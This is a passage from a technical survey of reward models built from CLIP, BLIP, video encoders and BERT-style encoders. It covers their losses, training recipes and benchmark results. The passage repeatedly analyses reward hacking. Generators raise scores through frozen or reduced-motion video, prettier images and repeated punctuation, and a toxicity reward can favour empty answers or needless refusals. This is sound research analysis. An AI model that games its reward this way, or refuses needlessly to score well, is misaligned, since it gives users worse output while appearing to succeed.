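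Without the temperature, the gap would be 0.01 and the probability 0.5025, close to chance. Even the largest possible gap between two cosines, 2, would give a probability of only 0.88.

Pick-a-Pic also contains ties, and the formula above has no place for them. Kirstain and colleagues therefore describe each label as a pair of target probabilities $(p_1, p_2)$. It is (1, 0) if the user preferred image 1, (0, 1) for image 2 and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the targets:

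$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{2} p_i (\log p_i - \log \hat{p}_i)$$

When the target is (1, 0), the second term vanishes and the first becomes $-\log \hat{p}_1$, which is the pairwise loss again. For a tie, the sum simplifies to $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(4\hat{p}_1\hat{p}_2)$, which is zero when the two scores are equal and increases with the gap between them. With probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, it is 0.12.

The derivative of this loss with respect to the gap $s_1 - s_2$ is $\hat{p}_1 - p_1$, the predicted probability minus the target. The table shows this derivative for the example.

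| Label | Loss | Derivative | What a training step does to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First image preferred | 0.31 | −0.27 | Widens it |
| Tie | 0.12 | +0.23 | Narrows it |
| Second image preferred | 1.31 | +0.73 | Narrows it strongly, toward reversing the order |

Xu and colleagues apply the same loss to rankings by splitting each ranking into pairs and leaving out ties, so nine images can give up to 36 pairs. Kirstain and colleagues correct for popular prompts by weighting each example in inverse proportion to the number of examples that share its prompt. A prompt with 50 examples then counts about as much as a prompt with one.

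The loss depends only on the difference between two images' scores for the same prompt, so adding five points to every image scored for a sunset prompt would not change it. Training therefore gives no basis for treating a score of 22 for one prompt as better than a score of 21 for another. A developer who sets a single cutoff for all prompts is relying on a comparison the model was not trained to make.

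### Training recipes

Fine-tuning CLIP this way takes little compute. Kirstain and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP-H, a large open version of CLIP, for 4,000 steps on batches of 128 examples, with a learning rate of 0.000003. This took less than an hour on eight A100 graphics processors and covered 512,000 examples, less than one pass through the dataset. They measured accuracy on 500 validation examples every 100 steps and kept the most accurate version. They did not search for better settings.

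Wu and colleagues trained HPS v2 in nearly the same way, also using CLIP-H, 4,000 steps and batches of 128. They updated only the last 20 of the image encoder's 32 layers and the last 11 of the text encoder's 24. They searched for good settings by comparing accuracy on the HPD v2 test set, so the final accuracy on that set is probably a little too high.

ImageReward was harder to train. Its accuracy peaked quickly and then fell as the model overfitted, learning peculiarities of the training examples that don't hold for new ones. This is unsurprising with only about 8,000 training prompts and about 15 pairs for each. Xu and colleagues got the best results when they froze 70% of the transformer layers and carefully tuned the learning rate and batch size.

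They also tested how much the choice of encoder and the amount of training data affect the model's accuracy. For comparison, they added a reward head to CLIP and trained it in a similar way. The table shows preference accuracy, the share of held-out human choices that the model predicts correctly.

| Training prompts | CLIP | BLIP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | not tested | 63.07% |
| 2,000 | not tested | 63.18% |
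| 4,000 | 61.87% | 64.71% |
| 8,000 | 62.98% | 65.14% |

BLIP trained on 1,000 prompts did about as well as CLIP trained on 8,000. Xu and colleagues suggest this is due to BLIP's cleaner pretraining captions and its cross-attention, but the experiment can't separate their effects. Using eight times as many prompts improved BLIP's accuracy by only two points. With 6,399 comparisons in the test set, each figure has a sampling error of at least 0.6 points. The overall trend is believable, but individual increases, such as the one from 64.71% to 65.14%, could be noise.

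### Looks and prompt match in a single label

A single choice doesn't reveal why the person made it. The preferred image may match the prompt better, or it may just be prettier. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, show how this gives the model a shortcut. They split the score into two parts:

$$s(x, c) = a(x) + m(x, c)$$

Here $a(x)$ is the image's average score over all prompts, which captures its general appeal, and $m(x, c)$ is whatever depends on this particular prompt. For two images with the same prompt, the gap that enters the loss is

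$$s(x_w, c) - s(x_l, c) = [a(x_w) - a(x_l)] + [m(x_w, c) - m(x_l, c)]$$

If the preferred image is usually the prettier one, the model can lower its loss by improving $a$ alone. Training then does little to strengthen its ability to count objects or check positions, and the model may lose some of the ability it had before fine-tuning.

There is some evidence that fine-tuning CLIP on human choices makes it worse at matching captions to images. Su and colleagues gave reward models an image with one right and one wrong caption, and averaged the results over tests of composition, position and counting. CLIP scored 68.2% without fine-tuning, while PickScore and HPS v2, which are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, scored 63.8% and 66.3%. When the wrong caption swapped attributes between objects, CLIP scored 71.9% and PickScore 64.9%. ImageReward averaged 68.5%, but it started from BLIP, so comparing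 it with CLIP doesn't show the effect of fine-tuning. On most of the position tests, all four models scored close to chance, so there was little room for fine-tuning to lower the scores.

Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often picks a more attractive image than CLIP-H does, sometimes when that image matches the prompt less well. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) also reports that PickScore tracks aesthetic appeal far more than the details of the prompt, and that ImageReward puts more emphasis on the prompt. The paper attributes this emphasis to ImageReward's annotation criteria, but those criteria ranked fidelity above prompt match in most cases, so BLIP's cross-attention may be the better explanation.

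Kirstain and colleagues tried an alternative loss to preserve CLIP's general abilities. It trained the model to score the preferred image above both the rejected one and the images for all the other prompts in the batch. Accuracy on Pick-a-Pic was 65.2%, compared with 70.5% for the simple pairwise loss. Images for other prompts are mostly easy to reject, so they may have taken up much of the training signal without helping the model judge close comparisons.

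Su and colleagues turn the pairs around. Their extra training examples have one image and two captions, so that $a(x)$ cancels:

$$s(x, c_w) - s(x, c_l) = m(x, c_w) - m(x, c_l)$$

The wrong captions differ from the right ones in a single detail, such as "left" for "right" or a count that is off by one. The team made them from existing datasets, without new human labels, and mixed them with ImageReward's pairs at a ratio of about one to three. The model predicted 66.3% of the choices in ImageReward's test set, comparable to the best existing reward models, and kept much more of its visual understanding. It started from a small vision-language model, so it is unclear how well the same mix would work for CLIP, which has less understanding of position and number to preserve.

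### Separate scores for separate criteria

A different remedy is to ask people about each criterion separately. In *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues had three annotators rate both images in each pair from 1 to 5 for aesthetics, detail (including whether hands and faces were deformed), match to the prompt and overall quality. Their dataset has 918,315 pairs across seven subject categories. They used GPT-4 to write extra prompts for categories that had fewer, such as food and plants.

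The Multi-dimensional Preference Score (MPS) is a reward model that uses one network and takes the criterion as a third input, alongside the image and the prompt. Each criterion is a list of words. The list for aesthetics, for example, is "light, color, clarity, tone, style, ambiance, artistry", and the list for detail includes "face", "hands" and "limbs". CLIP's text encoder turns the list and the prompt into vectors, and the model estimates how relevant each word of the prompt is to the list. For a prompt about a black alpaca in a pink suit inside a restaurant, the model rates "pink" as relevant to aesthetics, and "pink suit" and "inside" as relevant to prompt match.

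The model then combines the image and the prompt through cross-attention, but hides the irrelevant words:

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}} + M\right)V$$

The queries $Q$ come from the image patches, the keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the words of the prompt, and $d$ is the dimension of the vectors. The mask $M$ adds 0 for a relevant word and minus infinity for an irrelevant one, so the softmax gives irrelevant words a weight of zero. The score is the inner product of the attention output and the prompt's summary vector, times a learned constant. The summary vector covers the whole prompt, so the score still depends on the prompt when no word passes the mask. The training loss is PickScore's, including its treatment of ties, summed over the four criteria.

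Zhang and colleagues tested the parts of the design on their own dataset.

| Version | Overall | Aesthetics | Prompt match | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore's design, trained on this dataset | 70.65% | 71.05% | 70.81% | 57.46% |
| With cross-attention | 74.11% | 71.83% | 73.02% | 58.79% |
| With cross-attention and mask (MPS) | 74.24% | 83.86% | 83.87% | 85.18% |
| Same design as MPS, one model per criterion | 73.51% | 80.54% | 79.68% | 76.81% |

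Without the mask, the network has no information about which criterion it is judging, so it gives the same answer for all four. Any signal that identified the criterion would have helped, so the jump from 58.79% to 85.18% on detail is not specific evidence for the mask. The last row is a fairer comparison, because each of those models has only one criterion to learn. MPS still beats them on all four, by 8 points on detail and by less than 1 point overall, which suggests that the criteria share useful information.

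The mask may serve mainly as a label indicating which criterion the network should apply. It is less clear that the mask works by finding the right words, since detail improved the most even though few prompts mention hands or limbs.

The same dataset shows what a single score leaves out. PickScore predicted 69.5% of overall preferences but only 56.7% of preferences about detail. On prompt match, CLIP without any fine-tuning reached 82.7%, ahead of ImageReward at 75.3% and PickScore at 70.9%. This fits Su and colleagues' finding that models trained on overall choices can get worse at checking the prompt. (The paper also gives almost identical figures for HPS v2 and its forerunner on all four criteria, which looks like a copying error, so its results for those two are best left aside.)

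### Accuracy before and after fine-tuning

The next table compares each reward model with its starting encoder on the test set from the same paper. It also includes the LAION aesthetic predictor.

| Reward model | Test set | Encoder before fine-tuning | Aesthetic predictor | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | Pick-a-Pic | 60.8% (CLIP-H) | 56.8% | 70.5% |
| ImageReward | ImageReward | 57.8% (BLIP) | 57.4% | 65.1% |
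| HPS v2 | HPD v2 | 65.1% (CLIP-H) | 76.8% | 83.3% |
| MPS | Zhang and colleagues' dataset, overall | 63.7% (CLIP) | 62.9% | 74.2% |

The rows are not directly comparable. Kirstain and colleagues give half a point when only one of the label and the prediction is a tie, and random guessing scores 56.8% under that rule. CLIP-H was therefore 4 points better than guessing, and PickScore almost 14. Guessing scores 50% on ImageReward's test set, so fine-tuning roughly doubled BLIP's margin, from 8 points to 15. The Pick-a-Pic test set has only 500 examples, but PickScore's gain of nearly 10 points over CLIP-H is well outside the sampling error of about 2 points. Each fine-tuned model also had an advantage because its test set had the same kinds of prompts and annotators as its training data.

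Much of the gain for HPS v2, which looks like the largest, may not require a better image encoder. The aesthetic predictor reached 76.8% on HPD v2 without using the prompt, which suggests that general appeal decided most of those choices. When Wu and colleagues froze the entire image encoder and trained only text layers, accuracy reached 78.4%. It rose to 82.3% when they also trained five image layers and to 83.3% with 20.

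The text encoder can achieve this because of how the score works. If fine-tuning adds the same vector $q$ to the vector of every prompt, then, leaving aside the rescaling to unit length, the score becomes

$$(u(c) + q) \cdot v(x) = u(c) \cdot v(x) + q \cdot v(x)$$

The extra term $q \cdot v(x)$ is a linear function of the frozen image vector, like the aesthetic predictor, so training the text side alone can add an aesthetic head to CLIP. Such a head could have provided about 13 of the 18 points that HPS v2 gained on HPD v2. It might have helped much less on Pick-a-Pic, where the aesthetic predictor did no better than guessing, although a head trained on Pick-a-Pic's own choices could have done better than LAION's predictor.

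The figures for PickScore, ImageReward and HPS v2 date from 2023 and mostly concern images from Stable Diffusion and other generators of that time. On the 2025 HPDv3 test set, which includes newer generators, PickScore and HPS v2 each predicted only about 65% of choices, and CLIP-H without fine-tuning predicted 48.6%, which is about chance. Even when Ma and colleagues trained CLIP-H on the 1.5 million newer pairs they had assembled for HPSv3, it reached only 63.5%. They used the same settings as for a vision-language model many times larger, so settings chosen for CLIP might have done somewhat better.

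## Building rewards for video from image encoders and masked video encoders

Developers of video generators can reuse reward models built for images, because every frame of a video is an image, but movement is harder to reward. *Video Generation Models* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how developers adapt video generators after pretraining, describes reliable supervision for properties that unfold over time as scarce and expensive. Most rewards for whole clips therefore come from encoders trained for other tasks, and the survey warns that these substitutes may introduce their own biases.

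### Averaging an image reward over frames

The cheapest video reward is the average of an image reward $r$ over the $N$ frames of a clip:

$$R(x, c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} r(x_k, c)$$

This form needs no judgments of videos. Prabhudesai and colleagues used it in VADER for HPS v2, PickScore, the aesthetic predictor and the object detector.

No term in the formula compares one frame with another. Suppose a clip has three frames that score 0.24, 0.26 and 0.28, for an average of 0.26. Playing the frames backwards doesn't change the average, so a video of a glass shattering gets the same score in reverse. Repeating the third frame for the whole clip raises the average to 0.28. Replacing every frame of a video with its highest-scoring frame never lowers the score, because an average can't exceed its largest term. The frozen clip also keeps any hints of movement in that frame, such as blur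 or a dog in mid-stride.

Prabhudesai and colleagues acknowledge that training on this reward could make all the frames identical or incoherent. They did not observe this, and they suggest that the generator's pretraining prevented it. Other results are less reassuring. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *InstructVideo*, found that applying HPS v2 densely to the frames made motion less continuous. They then divided each 16-frame clip into four segments and scored one random frame from each, but a plain average of the four scores still led to twitching shapes and flickering colours. Their final version multiplies the score of frame $k$, counted from 0, by

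$$w_k = e^{-|k - 8|}$$

Frame 8 has a weight of 1, and every frame in the first or last quarter of the clip has a weight below 0.02. The reward therefore acts almost entirely on the middle of the clip, and the rest depends on what the generator learned in pretraining. This weighting limits the damage but adds no information about motion. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) reports that a video generator trained on PickScore deteriorated early and fell far below its starting quality.

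Adding a score for consistency between frames, an obvious remedy, can make the problem worse. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, took AI-edited clips and made three copies of each with less motion. One copy kept every second frame and showed it twice, one kept every fourth frame and showed it four times, and one froze the first frame. In a study, 25 raters preferred the original to the first copy in 96% of votes and to the second in 98%.

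The table shows how some automatic scores ranked the same four versions. VideoReward, also known as VideoAlign, is a reward model trained on human judgments of videos. A random choice would be one of the three reduced-motion copies 75% of the time.

| Score | Original | Every 2nd frame | Every 4th frame | Frozen | How often a reduced-motion copy scored highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO consistency over time | 0.869 | 0.919 | 0.950 | 1.000 | 100% |
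| VideoReward, motion quality | −0.65 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.13 | 98% |
| VideoReward, match to prompt | −0.17 | −0.49 | −0.51 | −0.76 | 22% |
| VideoReward, overall | −1.54 | −1.38 | −1.43 | −1.51 | 76% |

The DINO score is highest when nothing moves. A combined reward that included prompt match, similarity to the source video and consistency over time favoured a reduced-motion copy in 97% of cases. Without the consistency term, it did so in 62% of cases, slightly above chance. When Li and colleagues trained an editing system on the full combination, motion fell by 61%. In a second system, motion rose by 19%, so training on this reward doesn't always reduce motion.

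Their own solution was to give the reward model the pixel differences between neighbouring frames as an extra input. They trained it to prefer original clips to reduced-motion copies, and also to copies with random jitter, so that it wouldn't simply reward movement. On the test clips it chose the original every time. With the same training but without the extra input, it chose the original over the mildest copies only 47% of the time, about chance. More training data of the right kind was evidently not enough when the model had no direct access to the changes between frames.

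Other teams add a separate reward for motion, computed from optical flow, an estimate of how each pixel moves between frames. *SHIFT* (2026) uses optical flow and the paths of tracked points to restore movement that generators lose when they start from a still image. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* (2026) adds an optical-flow term to a reward that combines HPSv3 with VideoReward's scores for prompt match and motion quality. The motion-quality score was highest for frozen clips in the table above, so the optical-flow term may partly serve to offset that preference. But the amount of movement is a poor reward by itself. In the tests by Li, Gao and colleagues, its correlation with human ratings of quality was −0.09.

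### The probability of an action

VADER also includes two rewards that take the whole clip as input. The first is the probability that a VideoMAE action classifier gives to the wanted action $a$:

$$R(x) = p_a(x) = \frac{e^{z_a(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}$$

Here $z_j(x)$ is the classifier's raw score for action $j$, and the sum runs over all its action classes. Prabhudesai and colleagues used the action's name as the prompt and passed the reward gradient back to the generator. The average probability rose from 0.14 to 0.79, while two methods that did not use the gradient reached only 0.21 and 0.23.

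These figures cover only the prompts used in training, and they come from the same classifier that supplied the reward. The paper reports no human judgments of whether the actions improved. The increase therefore shows that the generator learned to raise the classifier's scores, which it could do without producing better actions.

In the paper's example, "A person eating donuts", the classifier often mistook the original videos for baking cookies. After training, the person's face was clearer and the donuts had colours and sprinkles, which made them easier to distinguish from cookies. The videos may well be better, but these changes are to the appearance of the scene. The formula rewards them because the probability of an action also depends on the scores of competing actions. If donuts and cookies have equal raw scores and no other action is plausible, each has a probability of 0.5. Lowering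 the raw score for cookies by 2 raises the probability of donuts to 0.88, even if the score for donuts stays the same.

This reward is also limited to the classifier's list of actions. It suits a developer who wants one of those actions, but it can't measure how well a video matches an arbitrary prompt.

### Matching a whole clip to its prompt

Video-text encoders remove that restriction. Like CLIP, they produce vectors for a visual input and a text that one can compare, but the visual input is a clip. In 2024, no open reward model trained on human preferences between videos was available to Li, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *T2V-Turbo*, so they used two frozen video-text encoders, ViCLIP and InternVideo2. They combined each with an image reward on six random frames:

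$$R(x, c) = \beta_{\text{img}} \sum_{m=1}^{6} r_{\text{img}}(x_m, c) + \beta_{\text{vid}}\, r_{\text{vid}}(x, c)$$

The image reward $r_{\text{img}}$ was HPS v2.1, and the weights $\beta$ set the balance between the two parts. The team used this reward while training fast, four-step versions of two generators, pairing ModelScope with ViCLIP and VideoCrafter2 with InternVideo2. The table shows the results on VBench, a standard benchmark for generated video.

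| Reward during training | ModelScope, prompt match | ModelScope, movement | VideoCrafter2, prompt match | VideoCrafter2, movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.98 | 46.11 | 55.66 | 42.50 |
| Video-text encoder only | 71.35 | 55.00 | 67.55 | 25.00 |
| HPS v2.1 on frames only | 70.32 | 38.33 | 71.70 | 47.50 |
| Both | 74.47 | 66.39 | 74.76 | 49.17 |

Adding the video-text encoder to the frame reward improved prompt match by 4 points on ModelScope and 3 on VideoCrafter2. Its effect on movement is much less clear. Used alone, it increased movement in ModelScope's videos but reduced it by about two fifths in VideoCrafter2's. The two generators were used with different encoders, so the table can't show whether the generator or the encoder caused the difference. The frame reward also had mixed effects on movement, which fits the earlier point that its formula neither encourages nor penalizes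 movement directly.

A better encoder doesn't always make a better reward. InternVideo2 outperforms ViCLIP at finding the right video for a text, but replacing ViCLIP with it lowered ModelScope's prompt match from 74.47 to 70.41, almost the same as with the frame reward alone. Their weakness on motion may arise because the objects and setting in a single frame are enough to match many captions, much as CLIP can match many captions without word order.

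In the follow-up, *T2V-Turbo-v2*, Li, Long and colleagues (2024) found that training on videos with long, detailed captions improved visual quality, but the generator gained less from the rewards because the captions were too long for the reward models' text encoders. They therefore chose different training data for different goals. To improve motion, they added a separate signal taken from the movement in the training videos.

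### V-JEPA's prediction loss as a consistency reward

VADER's other whole-clip reward is the negative of V-JEPA's training loss, and it needs neither action labels nor captions. If an object changes shape for no reason, the hidden parts of the video are harder to predict from the visible ones, so the loss should rise and the reward should fall.

Prabhudesai and colleagues applied this reward to longer videos. Stable Video Diffusion turns a still image into a short clip. To triple the clip's length, they gave the generator its own last frame as the next starting image, then repeated the step. Small errors built up because the generator had never trained on its own output. In their examples, a teddy bear became deformed and a rocket's flight went wrong. After they trained the generator with the V-JEPA reward, the sample frames looked coherent.

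The paper's only evidence for this reward is a few examples, with no consistency score or human comparison. It also doesn't report how much the objects moved. That matters because a still clip is very easy to predict, so a generator could raise this reward by reducing motion.

### The V-JEPA 2 surprise score

*Improving the physics of video generation with VJEPA-2 reward signal* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later described the winning entry in a 2025 competition on PhysicsIQ, a benchmark of physical realism. The method, which used a reward from V-JEPA 2, raised the score of MAGI-1, a large video generator, from 56.31 to 62.64 when the model continued a real video, and from 30.23 to 36.86 when it started from a single image. Most of the same team developed the method further in 2026 under the name WMReward.

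WMReward slides a window along the generated video. Each window has $C$ context frames followed by $M$ future frames. If the context ends at frame $k$, the encoder $E$ first processes the context alone, and the predictor $P$ estimates the vectors of the future frames from it, with $\Delta$ marking their positions:

$$\hat{z}_k = P(E(x_{k-C+1:k}), \Delta)$$

The encoder then processes the whole window, including the future frames that the generator actually produced:

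$$z_k = E(x_{k-C+1:k+M})$$

Only the parts of $\hat{z}_k$ and $z_k$ that belong to the future frames enter the comparison. Call these parts $\hat{f}_k$ (predicted) and $f_k$ (observed). The surprise $s_k$ in one window is one minus their cosine similarity, and the surprise score $S(x)$ is the average over all $n$ windows:

$$s_k = 1 - \cos(\hat{f}_k, f_k), \qquad S(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k s_k$$

A perfect prediction gives a surprise of 0. Lower surprise means higher reward, so the reward is

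$$R(x) = -S(x)$$

The minus sign is easy to miss because Yuan and colleagues (2026) print the formula for $S$ as the reward itself. But they describe videos that match the predictions closely as getting higher rewards, and they subtract the score's gradient when steering the generator. The 2025 report has the opposite slip, since it keeps the video with the lowest surprise but defines surprise as plain cosine similarity, which is high when the prediction is good.

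In the main experiments, each window has 8 context frames and 8 future frames, and successive windows start 8 frames apart. A five-second clip at 16 frames per second has 80 frames, which gives nine one-second windows. A window this long can catch an object that vanishes or a ball that suddenly changes course, but it is too short for a mistake that appears only over several seconds, such as a cup that reappears in the wrong place long after someone has hidden it.

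Averaging can also hide a brief violation of physics. Suppose clip A has a surprise of 0.10 in eight windows and 0.30 in the ninth, where a ball passes through a wall. Clip B obeys physics throughout but has a busier scene, with a surprise of 0.13 in every window. Clip A gets the higher reward because its average surprise is only 0.122. The score is therefore safer for comparing versions of the same scene than for comparing different scenes.

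### Results on PhysicsIQ

PhysicsIQ tests whether a generator can predict what happens next in a real scene. The generator receives a text prompt and either three seconds of video or only the last frame of that video, and produces the next five seconds. The score combines four comparisons between the generated video and the real one, three of which measure how much the areas where things move overlap.

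Yuan and colleagues generated 16 candidate videos for each scene and kept the one with the lowest surprise. For comparison, they also chose candidates by VideoMAE's pixel reconstruction error and by asking Qwen3-VL, an 8-billion-parameter VLM, whether the video showed good physics.

| Generator and starting point | No selection | VideoMAE | Qwen3-VL | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGI-1, from video | 55.22 | 54.71 | 54.42 | 60.34 |
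| MAGI-1, from an image | 29.77 | 29.95 | 30.21 | 36.56 |
| Wan2.2, from an image | 38.26 | 37.91 | 38.51 | 44.39 |
| Sora 2, from an image | 42.30 | 42.94 | 42.54 | 46.43 |
| vLDM, from an image | 27.76 | 29.42 | 28.51 | 32.90 |

V-JEPA 2 improved the score by 4 to 7 points in every row, while neither alternative added as much as 2. Also using the gradient of V-JEPA 2's score to guide generation raised MAGI-1's result on video continuation to 62.00. Selection by V-JEPA 2 helped in all ten combinations of encoder size, window length and frame rate, with results between 57.09 and 60.78, compared with 55.22 without selection.

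The reward seems to catch errors in when things move more than errors in where they move. When MAGI-1 started from an image, selecting videos with the reward barely changed the overlap between the places where things moved in the real and generated videos, from 0.252 to 0.253. The overlap in both place and time rose from 0.146 to 0.239.

The comparison with Qwen3-VL tested only a fairly small model with a single yes-or-no question, so it doesn't rule out better results from a larger VLM or a more careful prompt.

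### Why features may work better than pixels

VideoMAE and V-JEPA 2 both learn by filling in missing video, so the gap between them needs an explanation. A likely one is that much of what happens to individual pixels is unpredictable. When water pours into a glass, the general shape of the flow follows from the earlier frames, but the position of every highlight and bubble doesn't. One can think of the prediction error as having two parts:

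$$\text{error} = \text{error in the course of events} + \text{error in unpredictable detail}$$

Only the first part is useful for judging physics. With a pixel loss, the second part can be large and vary a lot among 16 candidates for the same scene. The choice then depends mainly on texture, lighting and sharpness, and may be close to random as a judgment of physics. The VideoMAE column in the table is consistent with this. V-JEPA's targets are learned vectors that can leave out unpredictable detail, so a larger share of the remaining error may come from what happens in the scene.

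V-JEPA is also better than VideoMAEv2 at identifying physically impossible videos, which suggests the same conclusion. But these results don't isolate how the prediction target affects a reward, because VideoMAE and V-JEPA 2 also differ in size and training data. The matched comparison by Bardes and colleagues measured only classification. A similar experiment using two matched encoders as rewards would test the effect more directly.

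### Prompts, stillness and materials

The surprise score has no term for the prompt. This matters more when a generator starts from text alone than on PhysicsIQ, where the starting frames largely fix the scene. Yuan and colleagues tested text-only generation on VideoPhy, a set of 344 prompts about physical interactions, with eight candidates for each prompt. A VLM judged whether each video followed the prompt and whether it obeyed physics. The table shows the percentage of videos that passed.

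| Generator | Physics, before | Physics, after | Prompt, before | Prompt, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGI-1 | 25.0 | 32.8 | 54.4 | 45.3 |
| vLDM | 28.0 | 34.9 | 56.9 | 50.3 |
| Wan2.2 | 18.1 | 20.9 | 63.5 | 55.2 |

For MAGI-1 and Wan2.2, the loss in prompt match was larger than the gain in physics. The reward may favour candidates in which the requested event never happens, since an uneventful scene is easier to predict. Ma, Xiang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *VR-JEPA* that V-JEPA's features describe how a scene changes, but not how it should change to satisfy an instruction. They trained a new predictor that also takes the instruction as input, and used its predictions to guide a video generator. On a benchmark of visual reasoning tasks, success rose from 50.3% to 56.0%.

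Human ratings showed less of a trade-off between physics and prompt match than the VLM judge's scores did. In a study of 100 VideoPhy generations, viewers who had a preference chose the WMReward version for physics 59.3% of the time with MAGI-1 and 56.2% with vLDM. For prompt match, they chose it about half the time (50.5% and 49.0%). The WMReward versions used guidance as well as selection.

On PhysicsIQ, the win rates for physics were lower, at 54.9% for MAGI-1 and 53.1% for vLDM. The paper reports 198 annotations for each generator. If these are single judgments, the sampling error is at least 3.5 points, and neither result is clearly different from an even split. A second measure, which counts ties as half a win, is 58.7% for MAGI-1. Counting ties this way should bring the win rate closer to 50%, so the two measures presumably combine the annotators' answers differently. On both measures,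 the improvement people noticed was modest compared with the gains on the benchmark.

WMReward may still favor videos with little movement. It slightly improved VBench's scores for smoothness, flicker and consistency on most of the generated videos, but a frozen clip would also score well on these. The paper's quality table includes no measure of how much the videos moved. The PhysicsIQ gains are more convincing here because a frozen video would not match the movement in the real footage.

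The risk is greater when developers train a generator on the prediction error, since training can push it well beyond the videos it would normally produce. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PhysForce*, did this with a generator that shows how a scene responds to a push or to wind. They added two safeguards. The first is a weight $W_i$ for each part of the video, which is larger where a separate network detects a response to the force:

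$$R(x) = -\frac{\sum_i W_i\, \|\hat{z}_i - z_i\|_1}{D \sum_i W_i}$$

Here $D$ is the length of the vectors. Without the weights, a large static background can dominate the average. The second safeguard is a gate that discards videos with too little or too much motion, unstable frames, or poor image quality before they affect training.

| Version of PhysForce | Agreement between motion and force direction | Strength of motion |
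|---|---|---|
| Before training on the reward | 0.625 | 2.063 |
| With the gate but no weights | 0.592 | 1.540 |
| With the weights but no gate | 0.621 | 2.205 |
| With both | 0.782 | 2.488 |

These results are for scenes unlike those in the force-labelled training data. With only one safeguard, training on V-JEPA's error did not improve direction. Without the weights, motion also became about 25% weaker. Xu and colleagues added the gate partly to prevent static videos, but motion didn't collapse when they removed it, so in this experiment the weights did more to preserve movement.

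These adjustments cannot correct every physical error, because V-JEPA 2 has learned little about some of them. Yuan and colleagues found that it captures weight and friction only to a limited degree, and that selection often failed to help with mirror reflections and siphons. Selection also failed on sudden events, such as a bottle overflowing or a lit match making a balloon explode. An explosion is hard to predict from the frames just before it, so a video of a realistic explosion may get a lower reward than one in which the balloon stays intact above the flame.

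## Building rewards for text from BERT-style encoders

A language model produces text one token at a time, and a token can't change by a small amount the way a pixel can, so it's hard to pass a reward gradient back to the generator. Developers instead use text rewards to choose among finished answers or to train the generator with a policy gradient, a reinforcement learning update that needs only the reward's value.

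BERT and its successors RoBERTa, DeBERTa and ModernBERT process a whole text at once, so the vector for each word reflects the words on both sides of it. Most have fewer than half a billion parameters, so they take little compute to run. BERT's summary vector represents a text poorly without fine-tuning, so a reward that uses a frozen encoder has to rely on either the vectors of single words or a classifier already fine-tuned for another purpose.

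### Similarity to reference text

If a developer has examples of good text, the reward can measure how closely new text resembles them. Schmidt and Hofmann (2020), in *BERT as a Teacher*, compared a generated sentence $s$ with a reference $s^*$ word by word:

$$R(s, s^*) = \frac{e^{-\gamma d_1^2} + e^{-\gamma d_2^2} + \dots + e^{-\gamma d_T^2}}{T}$$

Here $T$ is the number of words, $d_t$ is the distance between BERT's vectors for the two words at position $t$, and $\gamma$ sets how fast the credit falls with distance. With the paper's value of $\gamma = 0.06$, the credit is 0.74 for a word whose squared distance from its counterpart is 5, and 0.05 for one whose squared distance is 50. The traditional alternative, BLEU, counts short runs of words that the two texts share. BERT's vectors depend on context, so the vector for "bank" in a sentence about money is far from the one for "bank" in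 a sentence about a river.

Schmidt and Hofmann's generator wrote sentences without a prompt, so all 500,000 training sentences served as references. To avoid comparing each output with them all, they grouped BERT's vectors for each vocabulary word into at most 100 clusters and compared each generated word only with the cluster centres for that word.

The reward detected problems that BLEU mostly missed. When the researchers spliced together halves of unrelated sentences that shared a conjunction, the real sentences scored higher than the spliced ones, even at points more than ten words from the join. BLEU's gap was about a tenth as large.

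Training on the BERT reward alone led the generator to repeat punctuation and common function words, whose BERT vectors behave differently from those of other words. Schmidt and Hofmann therefore mixed the reward with BLEU, giving BERT a weight of 0.25. They measured quality by perplexity under GPT-2, which is low when GPT-2 assigns the text a high probability. Perplexity was 944 without reinforcement learning and 224 with BLEU alone. With the mixture it was 118, close to the 111 measured for real sentences. But about 95% of the sentences generated with the mixture contained direct speech, compared with 40% of the training data, and many followed the same few templates.

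BERTScore, a metric from 2019, matches the words of an answer to those of a reference by the cosine similarity of their BERT vectors. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, used it as the reward in GRPO, and the models got worse. On a five-point scale judged by GPT-4, a 3-billion-parameter model fell from 3.59 to 3.49 and a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 3.21 to 2.47. A likely reason is that an open question has many good answers, most of which don't resemble the reference. The paper gives an example in which BERTScore assigns nearly the same score to a good answer and a poor one, and GRPO can magnify such small, unreliable differences.

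### Sentiment and toxicity classifiers

A sentiment classifier can supply a reward without any reference text. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used one in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), which introduced a way to train a generator on preferences without a separate reward model. In one experiment, GPT-2 continued the opening words of film reviews, and a classifier built from RoBERTa estimated the probability that each continuation was positive. The more positive continuation in each pair counted as preferred.

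The classifier replaced human annotators, so the researchers could measure the reward exactly and compare how much each training method gained for a given departure from the original generator. The experiment was a good test of training methods but a poor model of what people want from a film review, because a string of compliments can score well even if it says nothing about the film.

Toxicity classifiers have a similar limit. If the reward is $1 - p_{\text{toxic}}(y)$, where $p_{\text{toxic}}(y)$ is the classifier's probability that answer $y$ is toxic, an empty answer or a needless refusal can score close to 1. Such a reward is safer when combined with others, including one that measures whether the answer is useful.

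### CLIP as a reward for captions

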